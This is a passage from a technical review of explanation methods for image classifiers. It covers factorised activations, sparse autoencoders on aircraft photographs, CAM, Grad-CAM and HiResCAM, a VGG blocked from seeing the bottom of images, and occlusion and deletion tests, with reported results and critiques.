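Olah and colleagues show a map of where each group is present and a synthetic picture of what it represents, so the reader sees a handful of groups instead of the tens of thousands of activations in a layer. The dog-and-cat program uses six groups to decide which cells should share part of their pictures.

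Factorisation also loses information, because a few groups can't reproduce every activation. Someone has to choose the number of groups, and choosing too few may put the ear and the snout in the same group. Olah and colleagues report from experience that NMF groups seem more independent and meaningful than groups that allow negative values, but they didn't measure this. They also calculate the groups separately for each photograph, so "group 3" in one doesn't correspond to "group 3" in another. Colin and colleagues avoid this by factorising the activations from 300 images together.

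The groups describe the response, so an "ear" group may have little effect on the classifier's answer. Olah and colleagues suggest factorising other quantities for other purposes, such as the gradients to find what would change the network's behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders on aircraft photographs

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each cell's activations as a long list of feature values, most of them ideally zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list. The same features apply to every photograph. It can also handle negative activations, whereas NMF can't be used on networks such as ConvNeXt without transforming the activations first. For ReLU layers, Colin and colleagues prefer NMF, because a sparse autoencoder may learn negative directions that can't occur there and because its results depend heavily on the training settings.

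Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a small ConvNeXt. The network had learned to sort photographs into 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy on the test set. Its last stage has a 7 by 7 grid with 768 channels, so each photograph provides 49 vectors $x$. After subtracting the average activations, the autoencoder calculates

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

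where $z$ has 8,192 features. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$, plus 0.01 times the average size of the features, which pushes most of them towards zero. The reconstructions accounted for 99.78% of the variance in the test activations.

To interpret a feature, Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated it most. He selected eight features for testing, including separate ones for airliner windows, business jet windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. All 50 patches for one landing-gear feature came from Boeing 737s. None of the eight responded to only one kind of part. The landing-gear feature, for example, also responded to engines.

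Sharma then blurred the patch where a feature was strongest and compared the effect with blurring a random patch of the same photograph. In a separate test he set the feature to zero inside the network and left the photograph alone. The figures are averages over the eight features:

| Change | Drop in correct class's logit | Drop with random control | Predictions changed (%) | Changed with random control (%) |
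|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0 | 4.5 |
| Zero the feature in one cell | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero the feature in all 49 cells | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |

The blurring results are good evidence that the pixels in these regions affect the decision. They also bear on the cause claim. Blurring one patch lowered the feature's activation by 0.310, while blurring the 3 by 3 block lowered it by 1.578, so much of what activates the feature lies outside the square that an overlay would highlight.

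Zeroing a feature tests whether the response itself matters, and the effect was tiny. This is partly because the network averages the 49 cells right after this layer, so a change in one cell reaches the classifier at one forty-ninth of its strength. Sharma suggests that the classifier also relies on many features at once. If so, removing them one at a time would underestimate the importance of, say, landing gear in general. Removing several related features together remains to be tested.

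The study covers one network, one collection and one autoencoder, and Sharma chose the eight features by hand because they looked interpretable. The random control also doesn't show how much the autoencoder adds to a simpler map, because a random patch may well contain sky or tarmac, while a patch that strongly activates a feature is probably on the aircraft. Blurring the patches with the highest summed absolute activation would be a stricter control. If that lowered the logit just as much, the features would still describe what the layer responded to, but they would locate the pixels that matter no better than a summed map.

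## Weighting channels by class

Like many other networks, the ConvNeXt in Sharma's aircraft study averages each channel over all 49 cells shortly before it classifies a photograph. If a single linear layer follows the average, as in ResNet-50, one can calculate exactly how much each cell raised or lowered the score of a given class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, called a picture of these amounts a class activation map (CAM). A CAM adds up the channels at each cell, as a summed map does, but first multiplies each channel by its weight for that class in the linear layer.

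### Dividing a class score among the cells

Global average pooling reduces each feature map to one number, its average over the $H \times W$ cells. The linear layer multiplies channel $k$'s average by a weight $w_k^c$ for class $c$, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b_c$, the bias. The logit of class $c$ is therefore

$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)\right) + b_c$$

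The order of the two sums makes no difference, so one can add up the channels first:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j) + b_c, \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i,j)$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM), and the logit is its average plus the bias. Zhou and colleagues use a sum over cells instead of an average. They also set the bias to zero, which they say has little or no effect on classification. If every weight is 1, $M_c$ equals $S$, so a summed activation map is the CAM of an imaginary class for which every channel is equally strong evidence.

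Take the three-channel example used for the overlay, with sums of 6, 2, 3 and 1. Suppose the linear layer has weights of 1, 0.5 and −1 for class A, weights of −0.5, 0 and 1 for class B, and no bias:

$$M_A = \begin{bmatrix}5&-0.5\\-3&-1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{bmatrix}-2&1\\3&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The logits are the averages of these maps, 0.125 for A and 0.75 for B, so the network predicts B. The top left cell is the brightest in the plain sum, but its value in B's map is −2, the only negative value in that map. If its activations were all zero, B's logit would rise to 1.25. The plain overlay would therefore mislead someone who took it as the reason for the prediction, because its brightest cell made B less likely.

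A CAM's values add up to the logit, so the map supports the decision claim for the activations in this layer. It doesn't establish the cause claim, because each cell's receptive field is much larger than the square an overlay highlights.

In an overlay, min-max scaling turns A's map into opacities of 1, 0.31, 0 and 0.25, so two cells with negative values, which lower A's logit, are still faintly visible. Replacing negative values with zero before scaling leaves only the top left cell visible.

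A single CAM has another weakness. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every weight of every class would not change any probability. It would, however, add the plain sum to every CAM. B's map would become 4, 3, 6 and 2, and the top left cell would now seem to favour B. Training is unlikely to produce a large shift of this kind, because it never pushes all the classes' weights for a channel in the same direction at once. Still, for the question of why the network chose B over A, the difference between the two maps is safer, since no such shift can alter it:

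$$M_B - M_A = \begin{bmatrix}-7&1.5\\6&2\end{bmatrix}$$

### Finding objects in ImageNet

VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its last pooling layer, so the derivation doesn't apply to it. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed everything after the last convolutional layer, which left a 14 by 14 grid, and added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and one linear layer. They then trained the modified network further on ImageNet. They did something similar with GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

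To find an object, they marked the cells above 20% of the CAM's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region, much as SCDA does with its mean threshold. An answer had to have both the right class and a good box. The comparison method used the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. These are error rates in per cent on the validation images, where top-5 means that the network could offer five classes, each with its own box:

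| Network and map | Wrong class, top-1 | Wrong class or box, top-1 | Wrong class or box, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt VGG, CAM | 33.4 | 57.20 | 45.14 |
| Rebuilt GoogLeNet, CAM | 35.0 | 56.40 | 43.00 |
| Rebuilt GoogLeNet with max pooling, CAM | 35.6 | 57.78 | 45.26 |
| VGG, pixel gradients | 31.2 | 61.12 | 51.46 |
| GoogLeNet, pixel gradients | 31.9 | 61.31 | 50.55 |

The rebuilt networks classified slightly worse but located objects better. Average pooling also did a little better than taking each channel's maximum over the whole grid. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact that every weak cell lowers an average, so training with average pooling encourages the network to respond to the whole object, whereas a single distinctive part is enough to produce a high maximum.

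On the separate test images, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 37.1%, the figure in the paper's abstract, by submitting several boxes of different tightness for the most likely classes. They kept this rule because it helped on the validation images. The lower figure is close to the 34.2% error of an AlexNet trained with boxes, but a GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7%.

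### Later criticism of the scores

Using true boxes to choose such a rule is a form of training on boxes, even if the network is never trained on them. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that much of the progress after CAM came from such choices. Some papers had tuned their thresholds on the test images. Others had raised the combined score by improving classification, which does not show that the boxes were better.

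Choe and colleagues gave each method the same small set of images labelled with boxes for tuning, scored only the location, and picked the best threshold for each method. Across three photograph collections, five later methods averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM. They also scored a baseline that used the same blurred spot in the middle of every photograph. On ImageNet the baseline scored 48.9% and CAM 62.4%, so a method that doesn't use the image at all can get most of CAM's score.

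The same spot scored 54.4% on the CUB birds, averaged over loose, medium and strict overlap requirements. This isn't directly comparable with SCDA's 76.79%, but it suggests that the position of birds in photographs explains a good part of SCDA's success too.

Choe and colleagues' theoretical objection matters more for explanation. Suppose the sight of a duck's head makes "duck" 90% likely, water makes it 50% likely and a duck's feet make it 30% likely. On a perfectly accurate map of these values, a 40% threshold marks the water as part of the duck, and a 60% threshold leaves out the feet. No threshold selects the whole duck without the water, because the water is stronger evidence for "duck" than the feet are. Choe and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever some of the background is stronger evidence for the class than some of the object. A map that explains the answer correctly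 can therefore lose points for location, as with the bird recognised by its beak. They propose adding photographs of water without ducks to the training set.

The usual pass mark for boxes, a 50% overlap with the true box, is a further problem. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that scores on the CUB birds have reached 98.45% correct boxes, which makes the task look solved, although the overlap with the true boxes was still only 73.12%. The pass mark also counts a box with 49.9% overlap the same as one with 1%.

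### Grad-CAM

Rebuilding a network to explain it is awkward, since the explanation is then about a different network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the channel weights from gradients instead, so the method works on VGG-16 as it is. It has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and take the logit $z_c$ of the class in question.
2. Calculate the gradient of that logit with respect to every activation in the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
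3. Average each channel's gradients over the grid. This gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

4. Add up the channels with these weights, and replace negative totals with zero:

$$G_c(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(i,j)\right)$$

If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, raising any activation of channel $k$ by 1 raises the logit by $w_k^c/HW$. The gradient is the same in every cell, so the average in step 3 is also $w_k^c/HW$, and the weighted sum is the CAM divided by the number of cells. Scaling by the maximum removes that factor. Grad-CAM then equals CAM except that the negative values are gone. For class B in the example, the weights are −0.125, 0 and 0.25, and the map is

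$$G_B = \text{ReLU}\begin{bmatrix}-0.5&0.25\\0.75&0.25\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0&0.25\\0.75&0.25\end{bmatrix}$$

In a network with more layers after the grid, such as VGG-16, the gradients differ from cell to cell and depend on the photograph. The values of $G_c$ then no longer add up to the logit. Averaging the gradients also discards their positions, which can make the map highlight cells that did not contribute to the score. A variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging for this reason.

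On ImageNet, Grad-CAM with the original VGG-16 had a top-1 localisation error of 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM with the rebuilt network. CAM had a slightly lower top-5 error (45.14% against 46.41%). The scores are similar, but Grad-CAM has the advantage of using the original network, which classifies better.

Two variations that Selvaraju and colleagues tried show how little such scores reveal about class. Keeping the negative totals raised the top-1 error from 59.65% to 74.98% in a simpler version of the test, which fits their explanation that negative cells tend to belong to other objects. But using the absolute value of every gradient, so that evidence against the class counts the same as evidence for it, lowered the error to 58.19%. This makes the weights more like those of a plain sum, which are also never negative. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet pictures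 contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map for highlighting the wrong object.

### Pictures with two objects

A photograph of a dog and a cat is a better test, since a class-specific map should move from one animal to the other when the class changes. Selvaraju and colleagues show such a photograph with maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat", and each map covers only the named animal.

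They also ran a study with 43 online workers. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, and each contained exactly two labelled kinds of object. Workers saw a visualisation made for one of the two and had to say which one. The study used 90 pairs of photograph and category, each in four versions, and collected nine ratings per image.

The study's Grad-CAM images were sharp pictures made by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a detailed map of pixel gradients. Workers identified the correct category 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone, and 61.23% of the time when it was multiplied by Grad-CAM. With deconvolution, accuracy rose from 53.33% to 61.23%. Grad-CAM therefore adds information about the class, but 61.23% is a modest result, since guessing between two categories would be right half of the time. The study also didn't test the plain Grad-CAM heatmap.

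Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether the brightest point of each map lay on an object of the right class. A map could be blank if the network had predicted a class that wasn't in the picture. Grad-CAM's maps were correct 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for an earlier class-specific method.

Neither test shows whether the highlighted regions affected the classifier's output. A third test measured this by covering patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time and recording how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM was more faithful, but its correlation was still weak. Some of the mismatch may come from the covered patches, which look unlike anything in the training photographs.

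Grad-CAM has still been useful in practice. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network trained to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, suggesting that the network relied on gender. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement is consistent with a gender bias, though more balanced training data might have helped regardless of what the maps showed.

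Since each map has its own scale, a bright region doesn't mean that the network gave the class a high probability. In another example from the Grad-CAM paper, small changes to the pixels of the dog-and-cat photograph made VGG-16 give "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer" was about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The class probability is therefore worth printing next to the map.

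### One class for every cell

CAM and Grad-CAM require choosing a class before drawing the map. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, instead applies the linear layer to each cell separately and records which class scores highest there. If the bias is added in every cell, each class's logit for the whole image equals the average of its logits across the cells. In the 2 by 2 example, the top left cell gets label A and the other three get B.

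With an ordinary ResNet-50, at least one cell on the object had the correct label in 94.3% of ImageNet pictures, but only 33.7% of all cells on objects were labeled correctly. The correct label also appeared in the background in 34.5% of the pictures. Covering the object lowered this only to 28.7%, so the surroundings alone are enough to suggest the class in some pictures.

Karjauv also tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. It classified 7.2% of the whole pictures correctly, while the correct class appeared somewhere in the grid for 38.9%. He suggests that many of the mistakes arise when averaging dilutes the evidence for a small object. This is plausible, but a grid of 49 cells has many chances to include the right class. A fairer comparison would give the whole-picture classifier as many guesses as there are different labels in the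 grid. Five guesses already raise its accuracy to 24.8%.

A test with artificial pictures is more convincing. Each picture contained three to five different geometric shapes but was labeled for training with only one of them, picked at random. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures predicted the chosen shape about 26% of the time, which is as good as possible when any visible shape could be the answer. Yet 94% of the cells on shapes had the label of a shape that was really there. Evidently, a network can learn to locate each kind of object from a single incomplete label per picture.

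These grids depend on the linear layer. When Karjauv replaced it in another ResNet-18 with a three-layer classifier, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells with the correct label fell from 52.8% to 16.3%, possibly because the larger classifier relies on combinations of features that occur together only after pooling. VGG-16 also has three layers after its grid, so applying them cell by cell might mislabel many cells even if the sizes matched.

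One of his examples shows that covering part of a picture can be a misleading test. In a photograph of a spider on its web, ResNet-50 labelled cells on the web "spider web". After he covered the spider with a solid patch, some of those cells changed to "garden spider", which seemed to suggest that the web had been evidence for the spider. But when he removed the spider with an image generator, the cells stayed "spider web", and covering the same area of the new picture made them change again, so the patch caused the change, at least in this photograph. Filling the hole with realistic background is therefore a useful second test.

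### When to leave the channels unweighted

A class-weighted map is the right choice for questions about a class score. If someone wants to know everywhere a layer responded, weighting by class would hide some of those regions. In the example, Grad-CAM leaves the top left cell black for class B, although that cell has the strongest response in the grid.

Early layers are another reason to use the plain sum. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps of VGG-16 get progressively worse at earlier layers. A channel that responds to slanting edges may raise the "cat" score at the whiskers and lower it at a fence behind the cat, so no single weight suits the whole channel. A summed map of the same layer at least shows where the edges are.

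Some networks have no classifier. Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled pictures, and their output is a list of numbers called an embedding, which other programs can use for search or classification. Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, tested the plain channel average on two of these, SimCLR and SwAV. They compared it with RELAX, which hides random parts of a picture and measures how much the embedding changes. They also compared it with Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 trained with labels. The figures are percentages for 11,294 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects:

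| Network | Compared with | Brightest point on object, other method | Brightest point on object, plain average | Share of map on object, other method | Share of map on object, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with labels | Grad-CAM | 94.00 | 90.67 | 50.28 | 45.89 |
| SimCLR | RELAX | 88.29 | 92.14 | 46.19 | 53.32 |
| SwAV | RELAX | 85.47 | 89.90 | 42.96 | 50.13 |

The plain average found the object more reliably than RELAX, and it needs only one run of the network, while RELAX ran it on 2,048 masked copies of the image. But RELAX measures how masking affects the output, so its maps may be closer to what the embedding depends on.

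The plain average came close to Grad-CAM on the labelled network, but the researchers had excluded images with more than one class of object. Class weights add little when an image contains only one class. In their examples with two objects, the plain average highlighted both, while Grad-CAM highlighted mainly one.

Karjauv and Albayrak also show photographs that the classifier got wrong, in which the plain average highlights the labelled object and Grad-CAM highlights a different one. They count this in favour of the plain average. However, Grad-CAM's map may well explain the mistake better, since it was drawn for the wrong answer and the other object is a likely reason for that answer. They also write that activations after ReLU represent "a positive contribution to the output". That doesn't follow, because the top left cell in the example lowers B's logit even though its activations are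 all zero or positive.

A network without a classifier may still produce a score to explain. *Feature Activation Map* (2023) covers networks that compare pictures, such as those used in image search, and weights each channel by its contribution to the similarity score. The resulting map can help explain why two pictures matched, which a plain sum can't. Another option is to train a linear layer as a classifier on top of the network. Karjauv did this for several self-supervised networks, using pictures of everyday scenes with one label each. With a ResNet-50 trained by a method called DINO, the correct class appeared on the object in 87.1% of the pictures. These maps explain the added classifier, and they explain the self-supervised network only through that classifier.

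### Maps that the network uses for pooling

A map can affect a decision without being specific to any class. Torres, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-based pooling for interpretable image recognition*, replace global average pooling with a weighted average, in which some cells count more than others. Their method, CA-Stream, calculates the weights from a list of numbers $q$, with one number per channel:

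$$a = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}\sum_k q_k A_k\right)$$

The softmax runs over the cells. The expression inside the brackets is a weighted sum of channels, as in CAM, but with the same $q$ for every class. CA-Stream updates $q$ at five depths of the network using the photograph's activations. The original network and its classifier stay fixed while the added part trains.

With pooling of this kind and one linear layer, the logit becomes

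$$z_c = \sum_{i,j} a(i,j)\,M_c(i,j) + b_c$$

If every $q_k$ in the example were 1, the sum inside the brackets would be the plain sum, and the top left cell would get 75% of the total weight. The logits would change to 3.28 for A and −0.99 for B, so the network would choose A. As in Koerber's network, the map affects the answer, but you need $M_c$ to see which answer a cell favours, because the map gives the top left cell the most weight for both A, which it supports, and B, which it opposes.

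CA-Stream barely changed accuracy, which went from 74.55% to 74.70% for ResNet-50 and from 83.72% to 83.51% for a ConvNeXt. Torres and colleagues then masked the photographs with Grad-CAM maps made using the old and new pooling. The new pooling reduced the average drop in the predicted class's probability from 13.04% to 12.54% for ResNet-50 and from 33.72% to 19.45% for the ConvNeXt. A smaller drop suggests that the mask kept more of what the classifier relied on. Both networks did worse with the new pooling on a test that gradually blackens the highlighted pixels, where the score should fall quickly.

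The smaller drops are hard to attribute to better maps. Torres and colleagues report that the Grad-CAM maps look similar with either pooling, as they expected. But the new pooling changes the classifier's predictions, and a classifier that gives little weight to blank regions should be less affected by masking even if the map stays the same. Masking the photographs with the old maps and classifying them with the new pooling would separate the two effects.

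## A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its effect on a class score, but it can still highlight parts of a picture that the classifier ignores. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tested this with a classifier built to ignore the bottom of every picture. Grad-CAM highlighted the bottom, as did six of the seven related methods tested. The experiment is unusual because the correct result for that part of the picture is known in advance.

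### Blocking the lower rows

Their network is a VGG-16 without the last max pooling layer, so the activation tensor that enters the first fully connected layer has 14 rows and 14 columns. That layer has a separate weight for every channel at every cell. The researchers fixed all the weights for the lower nine rows at zero while they trained the network on ImageNet. The convolutional layers still compute activations in those rows, but no later layer uses them.

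Blocking nine of the 14 rows of cells cuts off much less than nine fourteenths of the picture, because the remaining cells have large receptive fields. Before the last pooling layer, the field of cell row $u$ covers pixel rows $16u - 90$ to $16u + 105$, counting from zero. The lowest row still in use is row 4, and its field ends at pixel row 169. The bottom 54 pixel rows, 24% of the picture, therefore can't affect the output. This leaves three zones:

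| Pixel rows | Cells at that height | Can these pixels affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 79 | In use | Yes |
| 80 to 169 | Ignored | Yes, through cells higher up |
| 170 to 223 | Ignored | No |

The network still classifies images fairly well. Its top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without blocked weights, and its top-1 accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the centre.

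### How much each method highlights the unseen strip

The researchers made two test sets, each with one picture for each of 100 kinds of animal. Each picture in STACK-MIX joins the top 170 pixel rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same kind of animal. These pictures have a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they asked an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, and cropped the pictures so that the lower animal was mostly in the strip the network cannot see.

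For each enlarged map $\Lambda$, they divided the L2 norm of the strip by the L2 norm of the whole map:

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\|\Lambda_{\text{strip}}\|_2}{\|\Lambda\|_2}$$

A map that ignores the strip scores 0. A map with the same value everywhere scores $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 0.49. Here are the average scores, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Source of the channel weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
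|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Averaged gradients | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Gradients and higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | Gradients scaled by activations | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | Class score after masking the picture with the channel | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for weights that maximise the masked picture's score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| AblationCAM | Drop in class score after zeroing the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
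| EigenCAM | First principal component of the activations | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate weight for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM does favour the part of the picture that the network uses, despite its score of 22.7%. Squaring that score gives the strip's share of the map's total squared value, about 5%, compared with 24% for an even map. The score varied a good deal between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points on STACK-MIX.

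In another respect, the score is lenient because it counts only the bottom 54 pixel rows. The cells over pixel rows 80 to 169 have no effect on the output either, so anything a map highlights there also comes from activations that the classifier does not use.

### One weight for a whole channel

Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients over the grid and applies the result to every cell, even if the later layers use only some of the cells. In the three-channel example, suppose the 2 by 2 grid goes straight into a linear layer with a weight for each channel at each cell. For some class, the weights at both upper cells are 0.5 for the first channel, 0 for the second and 2 for the third, and all the weights at the lower cells are 0.

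The gradients are the same as these weights, so their averages over the four cells are 0.25, 0 and 1. Grad-CAM gives

$$0.25\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} + 0\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix} + 1\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\3&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\\3&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The bottom left cell is the brightest, even though changing its activations would not change the logit. The third channel has a high weight because of the top row, and Grad-CAM applies that weight to the bottom row too.

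The test pictures are well suited to showing this. A filter that responds to a fox's face at the top of a picture will also respond to one at the bottom, so a second fox in the unseen strip activates the channels that have high weights for "fox". If the bottom showed an empty lawn instead, Grad-CAM might well highlight less of it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about untrained networks with one convolutional layer, ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled grid are zero, and all other weights, including the filters, are drawn independently at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. If the network has more than 20 filters, the Grad-CAM value at any position, averaged over these random networks, is above zero unless the image patch under the filter is completely black. The theorem gives a minimum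 for this average, which increases with the patch's brightness and the number of filters. This minimum is no lower in the lower half than in the upper half.

With random weights, Grad-CAM's weighted sum at an active position is as likely to be negative as positive. The final ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so the average is positive. In any one random network, an active position has about an even chance of staying dark.

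The trained VGG is better evidence than the theorem, because training could in principle remove the effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues reply that some networks stay close to their starting weights during training, and that networks since ResNet have usually ended in a single linear layer. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because ResNet's averaging gives every cell of a channel the same weight, so nobody could block the lower half without also blocking the upper half.

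This is evidence that Grad-CAM can fail in this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The weights in an ordinary VGG-16 also differ from cell to cell, but they probably don't cut off any cell completely. A milder version of the problem seems likely, for example if the network gives less weight to the corners.

### What follows for the plain sum

All the methods in the table weight the channels, so what follows about the plain sum is an inference. The plain sum uses the activations that enter the first fully connected layer, and the blocked weights come after that point. Setting the weights for the lower rows to zero in a trained VGG-16 might change the predicted class, but it would not change those activations or the map. If every weight in the fully connected layers were set to zero, the network would give the same class scores for every picture, and the summed map would still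 be as detailed as before.

In the example, the plain sum is still 6, 2, 3 and 1. The bottom left cell is half as bright as the top left one but contributes nothing to the logit.

For a picture of two foxes, the summed map would presumably be bright on both. The claim that the layer responded to the bright regions would be true for both foxes, but the claim that those regions affected the decision would be false for the lower one, and the map would not show the difference. EigenCAM is the closest method in the table to a plain sum, because it also ignores the class score, and it highlighted the strip slightly more than an even map would. The plain sum might do somewhat better or worse, and it would be easy to add to the experiment.

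### Multiplying cell by cell

HiResCAM avoids the problem by leaving out the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own gradient and then add up the channels:

$$R_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\,A_k(i,j)$$

In the example, the top left cell gets 0.5 × 4 = 2, the top right cell gets 2 × 1 = 2, and both lower cells get 0. The values add up to 4, which is the logit if there is no bias.

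Draelos and Carin prove that this works for any network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In a network that averages each channel before that layer, such as ResNet-50, HiResCAM gives the same picture as CAM and Grad-CAM. There is no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as the masked VGG, which has three. HiResCAM's map for the masked VGG is still dark in the lower rows because the gradient is zero there. In the upper rows, the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an activation, which might differ from the effect of removing the activation entirely.

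HiResCAM also leaves too much of the picture dark if one reads it as a map of pixels. On the masked VGG, its enlarged map was zero over the bottom 61% of the picture, but only 24% of the pixels have no influence on the output. A dog's paw at pixel row 120 may affect the prediction through a cell higher up, and HiResCAM would show the effect at that cell instead of at the paw. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions with a substantial influence on the output and no others. Grad-CAM does not meet this definition on the masked VGG because it highlights regions without such influence, and HiResCAM may not meet it either because it may miss regions that have it.

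People can prefer the less faithful map. Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of photograph and class, from a ResNet-34 that they had altered to remove the averaging. For most kinds of object, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' true outlines (31.8% against 29.1%).

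The difference may matter most in medicine. In chest scans where a network had predicted lung abnormalities, some Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart and the body wall, which would suggest that the network had learned something wrong. HiResCAM maps of the same predictions highlighted the lungs.

### Covering part of the picture

Occlusion tests don't require a choice of how to weight channels, because they change the picture and measure only the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and ran a modified AlexNet at each position. They recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation in one channel of the last convolutional layer, the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered picture.

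In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that channel responded to the dog's face. Covering the face lowered both the channel's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". So the pixels of the face caused the channel's response and also affected the network's decision.

The other two photographs gave different results. In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In a picture of people and a dog, the strongest channel responded to the people's faces, but the probability depended on the dog. An overlay of the strongest channel would have highlighted the wrong part of both pictures. The summed map includes the other channels, so it might also show the wheel and the dog, but it would not show that they mattered more than the lettering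 or the faces.

For the decision claim, it is better to record the logit than the probability. Suppose two classes have logits of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If covering a patch raises the second logit to 4, the probability of the first class falls to 50%, even though its logit is still 4. Selvaraju and colleagues recorded the change in the raw class score for this kind of map. They tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A square that is too small can also miss something important. If the network can recognise a car from either wheel alone, covering one wheel will barely change the score.

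Covering any part of the bottom 54 rows of the image would not change any of the masked VGG's logits, however bright the lower fox is in a summed map.

Deletion and insertion tests extend the idea to a whole map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits them to Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting where the map is brightest, and plots the class score as they disappear. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Neither test depends on how the map was made, so both work just as well on a plain sum.

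### When covering a region misleads

The main objection to all these tests is that pictures with missing patches look like nothing in the training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 often changed its prediction to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze", labels that fit a picture full of black squares, even when they removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the picture was missing, most of the new predictions had little relation to the original subject.

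This can make the test useless. The researchers applied a deletion test to four explanations of the ResNet-50's answers: its own, one from an identical network with a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. All four changed the network's answers at about the same rate. The class score could therefore fall steeply as a map's bright pixels are deleted, which usually counts as passing, even if the map is no better than a random one.

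One answer is to fill the gap with something more natural. The ROAD test estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings and adds a little noise. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) uses pairs of original and altered pictures, so it can fill the gap with the matching pixels of the original. An image generator can also fill the gap, as in Karjauv's test with the spider. But the filling may add new evidence. If a generator replaces a bird on a branch with leaves, the network may respond to the leaves.

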